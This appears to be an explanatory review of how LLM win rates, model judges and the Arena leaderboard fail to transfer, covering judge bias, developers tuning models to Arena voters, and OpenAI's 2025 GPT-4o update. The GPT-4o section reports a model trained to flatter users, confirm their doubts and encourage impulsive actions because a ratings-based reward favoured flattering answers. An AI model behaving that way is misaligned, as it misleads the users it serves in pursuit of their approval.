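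The researchers repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently the opponent AlpacaEval itself uses, was the second-worst choice, with a tau of 0.782 against the all-pairs ranking. Only Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, did worse, at 0.600. The researchers recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models. For more models, they recommend an opponent of middling strength, such as the SFT baseline OpenAI chose for InstructGPT in 2022.

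A better opponent would not have brought the rankings much closer to Arena's. Even the all-pairs ranking had a tau of only 0.495 with Arena's, so it put about a quarter of the pairs of models in the opposite order. (Tau is usually lower than the rank correlations given for Arena-Hard, and 0.495 corresponds to roughly 0.7 on that scale.) The mismatch must come mainly from the prompts or the judge. Arena's ranking was based on everything visitors asked, while the benchmark consisted of hard technical problems and creative writing, so the study can't show how much of the mismatch was due to the judge.

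### How often model judges agree with people

Strong model judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on general chat, according to the research summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Studies of more specialised work report lower agreement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority of three experts on research plans, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) with the majority view on which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *DSArena* (2026) with votes on AI agents' data analyses.

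| Task | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Research plans | GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% |
| Research plans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Persuasive arguments | One model judge | 72.0% |
| Data analysis | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Data analysis | GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% |

People disagree more on some tasks than others, so these figures don't show that judges get worse as tasks get harder. Two people judging the persuasive arguments agreed only 56% of the time. The judge agreed with the majority of raters 72% of the time, but a majority is easier to match than one person's choice. The average rater sided with the majority 65% of the time, so the judge's advantage over a person was 7 points rather than 16. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same problem in software tasks. When raters disagreed, pooling their ratings often made judges appear to match or surpass people.

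Some of the agreement between model judges and experts is also due to chance. The two judges of research plans agreed with the experts at nearly the same rate, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and 0.27 for Gemini. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini.

There is little evidence on how difficulty affects a judge's reliability within a single task. On the persuasive arguments, the judge agreed with the majority 75.0% of the time when it scored the two arguments far apart and 70.6% when it scored them close together. For reasoning problems, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) suggests that weaker judges become unreliable on hard questions because they can't identify the correct answer. Switching to Claude 4.5 as the judge reduced the errors.

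This could still be consistent with the results for Arena-Hard, where choosing harder prompts brought the judge's ranking closer to the voters'. Having a correct answer makes the judge and people more likely to agree only if the judge can identify that answer. Agreement might therefore rise with difficulty up to the limit of the judge's ability and then fall. To test this, the same judge and the same people would have to compare answers across a wide range of difficulty.

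A judge that often disagrees with people can still rank models accurately if its errors are random, because they cancel out over many comparisons. *Decentralized Arena* (2026) ranked 66 models by having models judge one another, and the correlation with human judgements reached 97%. But the judges' rankings in DSArena matched the human ranking only weakly to moderately. Some of the mismatch was probably noise, since there were only 500 comparisons. The judges also differed from people in a systematic way that more comparisons would not remove. They chose the faster of two analyses 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% for people.

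Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On research plans, a majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than GPT-5-Thinking or Gemini did alone. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, a panel of eight judges was worse at predicting people's choices than a single small model trained on human preferences.

### Judges that favour their own answers

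Model judges also tend to favour their own text. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers with those of other models, this would lower the other models' win rates. Dubois and colleagues tried two other judges while keeping GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Each row of the table gives four models' win rates under one judge.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
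|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Mistral Large gave itself a far higher win rate than the other judges did, but it also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 19.3% to 28.9%, almost the same change in odds. Much of its apparent favouritism towards itself may therefore be a weaker preference for GPT-4 Turbo's answers. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Mistral Large even put Claude 3 Opus above itself. But there were few models, and most had very different win rates, so this is only limited evidence that the bias doesn't change rankings.

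Choosing a judge from another company may not remove self-preference bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research that links this bias to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. A judge could therefore favour a competitor's model that writes in a style similar to the judge's own.

Arena launched its own model judge, AutoEval, in July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEval is a reward model trained on millions of visitors' preferences. Arena explains that AutoEval takes prompts and answers from recent comparisons, replaces one of the answers with the new model's, and estimates which one a visitor would choose. Arena then combines these estimates with human votes for the other models. Training on votes should bring AutoEval's choices closer to those of Arena's visitors than a general-purpose model's would be. But a new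 model may write in a way that the reward model hasn't seen, and OpenAI's reward model failed on such unfamiliar answers in 2020.

### New versions against old ones

The choice of opponent also matters when people do the judging. Bradley–Terry scores should predict win rates equally well for any two models, whoever made them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They added a multiplier, k, for pairs of related models:

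log-odds that A beats B = k · (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores predict. The researchers repeated the analysis on about 136,000 votes from 2025.

| Relation between the models | k, 2023–24 votes | k, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.17 |

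A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. For example, results against other models implied that Llama 3 70B would beat Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of their direct comparisons.

This is probably because related models share a tone, a layout and many of the same weaknesses, so voters decide on the few points where one is better. Voters' differences in taste matter more when the models are unrelated, which pushes the result towards 50%. In the 2025 data, votes were more one-sided between models that used similar wording, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

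The size of the effect depends partly on how the analyst treats ties, which are more common between related models. The figure of 1.37 excludes ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models, as Arena does, lowers it to 1.19. The 2025 results are less certain because that dataset is much smaller.

Correcting for the effect hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. In the 2023–24 data, the largest shift was 8 points, and the corrected and uncorrected scores had a rank correlation of 0.9999.

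The choice of opponent matters more to a developer comparing a new version with an old one. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, estimates from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were collected. About 260 votes directly between the two versions gave an error of 3 points, and roughly 400 would reduce it to 2.5, so a developer who can collect more than 400 should compare the versions directly.

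But the direct win rate doesn't reliably predict how the new version will do against competitors. Suppose the new version beats the old one 60% of the time, and the old one was evenly matched with another company's model. Bradley–Terry would predict that the new version also beats that model 60% of the time. With a multiplier of 1.37 for the two versions, the prediction falls to 57%. The same may apply when an RLHF model is compared with the SFT model it was trained from, since the two are closely related, but the Arena data don't cover such pairs.

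## Models tuned to the test: Arena data, Llama 4 and GPT-4o

A developer can raise a win rate by making a model better in general, or by fitting it to the prompts and voters of one test. Gains from fitting the test are much less likely to carry over. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains on Arena, using records of about 2 million comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. The paper discloses that the study began after one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

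### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues trained three models to see how much Arena data helps. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model and went through 1,300 steps of supervised fine-tuning, with 128 examples per step. They differed only in the share of examples taken from Arena comparisons. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

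They compared the models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to see whether any gain extended beyond Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Distance from opponent on Arena's scale | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 205 points behind | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 51 points behind | 64.4% |
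| 70% | 49.9% | level | 65.9% |

The gain of up to 112% given in the paper's abstract is relative, since 49.9% is 2.12 times 23.5%. About three quarters of the improvement came with the first 30% of Arena data.

Because the training budget was fixed, each Arena example replaced one from Cohere's collection. The experiment therefore can't show that the gain was specific to Arena data. Chat data from another source, such as WildChat, might have helped as much. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the answers. Each Arena comparison includes two models' answers, and a small model may improve by imitating a stronger model's answers, whatever the prompt.

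Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains are highly specific to Arena, but the scores are weak evidence for this. They fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 with 70%, so more Arena data did not steadily lower them. MMLU is also multiple-choice, and a model could write much better replies without getting any better at multiple-choice questions. InstructGPT, for example, easily beat GPT-3 on customers' prompts while trailing it on several academic tests. A win rate on open-ended prompts from outside Arena would have tested the conclusion directly.

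LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the 112% comes from a fixed benchmark with a model judge and no human votes, so it isn't reliable evidence about Arena itself. This is fair regarding the size of the gain, because Llama-3-8B's results showed that a model's win rate on Arena-Hard can be far from its win rate with voters. Doubling the Arena-Hard rate therefore doesn't necessarily double the rate with voters. But the two rankings usually agree, and it would be surprising if a change of 200 points had no effect on votes.

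The experiment may also understate what a large company could do. It used only supervised fine-tuning, without searching for the best settings. A company that has both the prompts and the votes can train a reward model on them and use it to teach its model what Arena's visitors like.

Companies have had unequal access to this data. Those that serve their models themselves receive every prompt Arena sends to those models, while groups whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

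LMArena objected to a figure of about 9% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. The figures differ mainly because the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' estimate to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of these models.

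### Prompts that change and repeat

Many of the prompts that visitors type into Arena are repeats, which should make it easier to train for than if every prompt were new. Singh and colleagues analysed 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates reduced the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wording.

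Memorising old prompts would give a developer only a modest advantage. Suppose a model wins every comparison on the 9% of prompts that its developer has seen before, and half of the rest. Its win rate would be 54.5%, a lead of about 31 points on Arena's scale. The real advantage must be smaller, because many repeated prompts are probably greetings and letter-counting puzzles, on which no model wins every vote. LMArena's May 2025 policy also provides for thinning out the most frequent prompts (LMArena, 2025).

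Knowing the current mix of prompts is probably more useful than knowing particular prompts. The share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had dropped back to 6.2% by January 2025. A developer who receives last month's prompts can follow such changes, which don't appear in an old public dataset.

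The drift also makes the scores of retired models harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from the first kind to the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking of all four models, because D's results came mostly from the first kind of task.

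The simulation uses invented, extreme win rates, so it shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much this has distorted Arena's. LMArena agreed to be clearer about retired models and promised in its policy to publicly list them from June 2025.

### The best of several noisy scores

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and it publishes scores only for models the public can use. Singh and colleagues found 27 anonymous models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They identified the makers by asking the models who built them, so the counts are approximate.

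A developer who tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score will, on average, have picked one that was partly lucky. Each measured score is the model's true score plus an error that depends on which votes happened to come in. If N copies of a model all have the true score s, and ŝ₁ to ŝ_N are their measured scores, then

E[ max(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_N) ] > s, for N of at least 2

even though each measured score is correct on average. The excess grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the opponents are about as strong as the model, the expected excess in points on Arena's scale is:

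| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 21 | 12 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

LMArena reached a similar figure in its own analysis, about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues report a much larger effect, about 50 points for 20 variants, from a simulation. (A summary box in their paper gives 100 points for 10 variants, which doesn't match their main text.)

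The estimates differ mainly because LMArena simulated identical submissions, as its technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* explains, while Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants that differed in quality. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than the 6 to 11 that sampling error alone would produce. On those figures, only about 3 to 8 of the 50 points would be luck, and the rest would come from choosing a variant that Arena's voters actually preferred.

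LMArena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to real models. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. This is reasonable if the variant that Arena's voters prefer is also the best one for other people. But Singh and colleagues point out that final candidates often excel at different tasks. A company may release one because it has a clear lead on Arena, and that gain, though real on Arena, may not carry over to other prompts or evaluators.

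Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the site itself by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B in March 2025 without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, as they should for identical models. Each interval extends about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary sampling error.

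Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions as well as luck. It is not evidence that Arena's scores are faulty, but a developer who is allowed to keep the higher score benefits from ordinary measurement error.

Luck affects a score less as new votes come in. LMArena's May 2025 policy therefore marked a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes from after its release, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. If Arena pools those 2,000 votes with 3,000 earlier ones, an 11-point excess shrinks to about 7 points. Arena's current policy covers any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. It treats the model's score as preliminary until there are enough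 new votes, but doesn't specify how many.

Arena still lets developers test several private variants, and it does not publish the scores of those they drop. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score. The software developer Simon Willison thought that withholding the scores was the most important issue and that Arena's first reply on social media had ignored it. He argued that if companies can hide their failed attempts, they have a strong incentive to game the ranking, and the public loses information about how reliably they build good models.

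The two sides also disputed whether the rules favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could test privately. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Even under the same rules, however, large labs would use private testing more because they have more variants to test.

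### When extra copies pay

Even if private testing were banned, developers would still have some reason to submit near-identical models. Hays, Li and colleagues proved this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) for a site where every submitted model is public and votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. They assume that a developer wants one of its models to rank first on some list, such as all models, open-weight models or cheap models.

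Adding a copy of a model gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues call the "lottery ticket" effect. It also gives the other models an extra opponent, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect of this becomes small as the number of votes per pair grows. A copy is therefore worth submitting when the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. In simulations based on Arena data, one or a few copies substantially improved the rank of some models.

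Small errors matter because the leading models are close. When Hays and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the top model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place, which is a lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. LMArena's estimate of an 11-point boost would therefore move a model up three or four places, though an 11-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.6% of comparisons. A user would hardly notice that difference, but it could determine which company announces that it has the best model.

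Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank, under which each developer ranks its own models before the vote. If the votes contradict that order, the models concerned all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had submitted its two identical Aya models, which scored 1069 and 1052, under this rule. Its best score would be 1069 if it had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, but both copies would get 1052 if it had ranked the other first. The second copy would therefore give Cohere no advantage over submitting only the copy it ranked first.

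If developers rank their own models correctly, the rule also makes the overall ranking more accurate. But it corrects only for sampling error, and no such correction can remove the real votes that a model wins from Arena's visitors after training on Arena's data.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

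LMArena then added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that it ranked 32nd on 12 April. The experimental version had used more formatting, frequent emoticons and longer answers, and Arena's voters tend to favour longer answers.

Meta had disclosed some of this. Its fine print, quoted in a news report preserved by the AI Incident Database, described the tested model as "optimized for conversationality". Meta later explained that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Heise online also reports that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models.

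In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had misread its policy and should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised new rules and announced the release of more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for the public to examine.

Selecting the luckiest of many variants can't explain a drop of 30 places. Even if the experimental model was the best of the 27 variants that Singh and colleagues found, luck would account for only about 13 to 22 points. On the March 2026 leaderboard, where scores may have been closer together than in 2025, the top 20 models alone spanned 56 points. Most of the difference must therefore come from how Meta tuned the two versions.

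Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed as much later that month in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He says it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of Arena. The released version, which by then ranked 35th, had no such tuning, he says.

Zuckerberg also says that optimising too much for benchmarks of this kind had "led us astray", because it had not produced the highest usage or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's own assistant. This is direct testimony that gains on Arena failed to carry over to other users, but he gave no figures and had a reason to play down a ranking on which his product had done badly. The two ranks show that the experimental version's score was a poor guide to the model people could use, but they don't show that the experimental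 version would have done worse elsewhere.

After deciding to leave Meta, Yann LeCun, who had been its chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

As of April 2026, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that a model available early on the site is identical to the one they will release, if they want its score published at launch. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate the model. This makes it more likely that a published score belongs to the model people will use, but a developer can still tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters if it releases that same model.

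### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Zuckerberg's alternative to Arena was to rely on what users of Meta's own product say and do. OpenAI had just used that kind of evidence to approve an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and had to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

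Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users while others kept the old model. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The users who got the update seemed to like it. It also did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored prompts to measure skills such as mathematics, coding and chat.

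OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, had doubts about the GPT-4o update. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not test for it, though its researchers had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because the results from users were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

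During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

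For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With a weight of 20% on the ratings, the combined scores are 0.74 for the candid answer and 0.66 for the flattering one. Raising that weight to 40%, without changing either signal, makes them 0.68 and 0.72, so training now favours the flattering answer.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it partly measured what the update had trained the model to maximise. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to flattering answers, a more flattering model will look like an improvement in a test that counts those ratings. Ziegler and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2019 about labellers who judge a model trained on their own choices.

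Unlike the tests on Arena, this one had actual ChatGPT users judge answers to their own requests. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames its focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may like a single flattering reply but be annoyed or misled after a week of them.

This account is plausible, but OpenAI published no figures to support it. Approval among users in the A/B test may have fallen as they got used to the model, in which case the win rate did not last. Or most of them may have kept liking it, and OpenAI withdrew it because it broke the company's own rules for model behavior, which discourage sycophancy. The win rate might then have lasted, but it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI monitored both user feedback and internal signals in the two days after the launch, but it doesn't say which counted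 for more.

Repeating the A/B test with new users would probably have given the same favourable result. New votes expose a lucky score, but they don't expose a model that has learned a test's tastes or one that makes a good first impression. Those problems show up under different conditions:

| Reason for the high win rate | New votes on the same test | Other prompts or evaluators | Same users after longer use |
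|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky score among many variants | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Training on the test's prompts and tastes | Stays high | Falls | May stay high |
| Answers that please only at first | Stays high | May stay high | Falls |

One model can have all three problems. A company might train several variants on Arena data, pick the one with the highest score, and find that users tire of its cheerful tone.

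After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch checks and give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback. It also committed to stopping a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. For some updates, it planned to have volunteers try the model earlier and comment on it. This could give people more time to notice faults that a quick rating misses, although the volunteers may differ from the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

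## Evaluation designs that test transfer

A proper test of transfer changes the prompts, the evaluators or the opponent and keeps everything else the same. Few of the studies so far did this. The last column of the table shows whether each design could test transfer of size, order or quality.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit to news | Models, labellers | Texts, and slightly the rubric | Order, quality |
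| Ouyang and colleagues, prompts written for GPT-3 | Models, labellers | Prompts | Size, order |
| Ouyang and colleagues, new labellers | Models, source of prompts | Labellers | Size, order |
| Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues | Models, judge | Prompts, and with them the reference answers | Order; size only head to head |
| Li and colleagues, Wild-Hard | Judge, filter | Source of prompts | Order |
| Jung and colleagues | Site, models | Subject, and with it voters and opponents | Size, order; quality in mathematics |
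| Petrova and colleagues | Models, survey questions | Group of evaluators, and with it the topics | Size, order |
| Dubois and colleagues, other judges | Answers, opponent | Judge | Size, order |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Answers, prompts, judge | Opponent | Order |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Voting site | The model itself | None |

Changing only the judge or the opponent is fairly easy because researchers can reuse existing answers. New prompts require new answers from every model and often come with new reference answers or voters.

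### Holding out users and evaluators

A test should hold out examples of whatever the result is meant to generalize to. A random split of prompts tests the model on new prompts from the same people. Testing transfer to new customers requires holding out every prompt from some customers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. To test transfer to new labelling companies, an evaluation has to hold out all labels from at least one company.

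The precision of such a test depends heavily on how many customers it holds out. Suppose the customers are hospitals, a model's true win rate varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a developer tests the model on 1,000 prompts. If the prompts come from 10 hospitals, the estimated win rate for hospitals in general has a margin of error of about 7 points. If they come from 100 hospitals, the margin is under 4 points. A calculation that ignores the differences between hospitals would give a margin of 3 points in both cases.

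### Test sets of increasing distance

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tests, ordered from the mildest change to the strongest. The paper is about AI agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks, where each attempt either succeeds or fails, but the same tests would work for win rates.

The mildest test holds out a random part of the benchmark. Passing it is only weak evidence of transfer, but failing it is a serious problem. The next test ranks the systems on all subsets but one, checks the ranking on the subset left out, and repeats this for each subset. A ranking from tasks about chillers and compressors, for example, might not hold for hydraulic pumps. The last test rewords the tasks, renames the equipment or adds irrelevant details.

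Rewording prompts may not be the hardest test of transfer. In one benchmark that Patel and colleagues discuss, the pass rate fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, and from 80.6% to 48.6% when the requests were as vague as an operator's might be. Developers should therefore say how each test set differs from the original prompts. For win rates, each set also needs a head-to-head comparison, because the reference answers may change along with the prompts.

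Patel and colleagues use the term *predictive validity* for the correlation between systems' ranks on the original test and their ranks on new tasks. They report it for a competition with 149 teams, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. The correlation was 0.69 among 20 teams on the planning track and −0.13 among 13 teams on the execution track. With so few teams, the interval around the execution-track correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public planning scores took only eight different values, so many teams were tied before the hidden evaluation.

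Patel and colleagues want leaderboards to rank systems by predictive validity instead of average score. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a correlation between two rankings describes the leaderboard as a whole and not any single system. Their actual proposal is a composite score for each system:

PV = α · (average score) − β · (spread of its ranks across the new tests) − γ · (spread of its scores across tasks)

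They have not yet chosen the weights or tested whether the composite predicts performance on new tasks better than the average score does. The correlation would be useful even without the composite, because a buyer could use it to judge how far to trust the ranking.

### Reweighting slices to a target population

If an evaluation reports win rates by slice, a buyer can estimate the win rate for their own mix of prompts:

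W(target) = π₁w₁ + π₂w₂ + … + π_K w_K

Here w_k is the model's win rate on slice k, and π_k is that slice's share of the buyer's prompts. Post-stratification applies the same formula to groups of evaluators.

If the test lacks some of the buyer's kinds of prompts, the formula can give only a range for the overall win rate. Suppose the kinds of prompts in the test make up 80% of the buyer's requests, and the model wins 60% of comparisons on them. The other 20% of requests are in Portuguese, which the test did not include. The model could win none or all of the Portuguese comparisons, so its overall win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 68%. To guarantee an overall win rate of at least 50%, it would need to win at least 62.5% of comparisons on the tested kinds of prompts.

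Wei-Jung Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, formally requires all the systems in a comparison to have results in every slice that the target includes. In AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web-browsing agents, the Llama agent had no results for one of the four groups of tasks. Huang therefore compared all four agents on only the other three groups, which answers a narrower question.

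Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 50 of 500 test prompts concern data processing, but data processing makes up 60% of what a company needs. Reweighting the results to match those needs increases the margin of error from about 4.4 to 8.5 percentage points, because the estimate depends mostly on those 50 prompts.

The slices must not overlap, or some prompts will count twice. Arena's categories overlap, since one prompt can be tagged as both code and mathematics. Reweighting also assumes that the prompts within a slice resemble the buyer's, which is doubtful for a slice as broad as "code".

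Huang also calculates how far the mix of prompts would have to shift to erase the leading model's lead. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, the answer is 20 percentage points, because A and the other model tie when the share of easy prompts falls from 80% to 60%.

### Crossing prompts with groups of evaluators

Because Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, their results mix what older people ask with what they like. A crossed design separates the two by having every group judge answers to the same prompts. Suppose younger and older people both judge models A and B on technology and health, and A's win rates are:

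| | Technology | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 64% | 48% |
| Older | 56% | 40% |

If 70% of younger people's own questions are about technology and 30% are about health, A wins 0.7 × 64% + 0.3 × 48% = 59.2% of their comparisons. If those proportions are reversed for older people, A wins 0.3 × 56% + 0.7 × 40% = 44.8% of theirs. A study in which people chose their own topics would find only the overall gap of 14.4 points.

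In the crossed results, A's win rate is 8 points lower with older people on either topic, so 8 points of the gap come from taste. The other 6.4 points come from the question mix. A's win rate is 16 points higher on technology than on health in both groups, and the groups' shares of technology questions differ by 40 points (0.4 × 16 = 6.4).

The calculation gives a single answer only because the difference in taste is the same on both topics. If older people instead gave A 64% on technology, as younger people do, but only 32% on health, the total gap would be 17.6 points. It would be 4.8 points if both groups asked the younger people's questions and 11.2 if both asked the older people's. The share of the gap that comes from taste would then depend on whose questions were used, so a study should publish all four win rates, one for each age group on each topic.

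Detecting that kind of pattern takes many votes. With 1,000 votes split evenly among the four combinations of age group and topic, the average difference between the age groups has a margin of error of 6.2 points. The margin of error is twice as large for the change in that difference from one topic to the other.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) used a crossed design that combined several model judges with several ways of prompting them. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy explained 1.2%, and the particular combination of the two explained 5.6%. A study with only one judge would have missed most of the prompting strategy's effect.

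The main drawback of crossing is that people have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask. Like OpenAI's labellers, they must guess what the prompt's writer wanted. One solution is to have each participant judge a few shared prompts as well as some of their own.

### Predicting first and checking afterwards

Another way to test transfer is to record a prediction from one evaluation and then collect new votes to check it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for reward models, which developers usually choose by benchmark scores in the hope that a model trained with them will please people.

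The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark has two parts. One has 16,038 votes by Arena visitors on answers from 20 models, and the other has questions with answers that a computer can check. Reward models were scored on both parts, and nine of them were each used to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B.

All nine copies of Llama were trained on the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt from the original model. For each copy, a different reward model ranked the answers, and the team used DPO to train the copy on pairs made up of the top answer and a lower-ranked one. Because only the reward model differed, any real difference between the copies came from it. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models.

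The next table shows the copies' Arena scores beside two of the benchmark scores from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post on Arena's site. Accuracy is how often the reward model preferred the answer a visitor had chosen. Rank correlation is how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the visitors' ranking. Both benchmark scores come from hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained copy |
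|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
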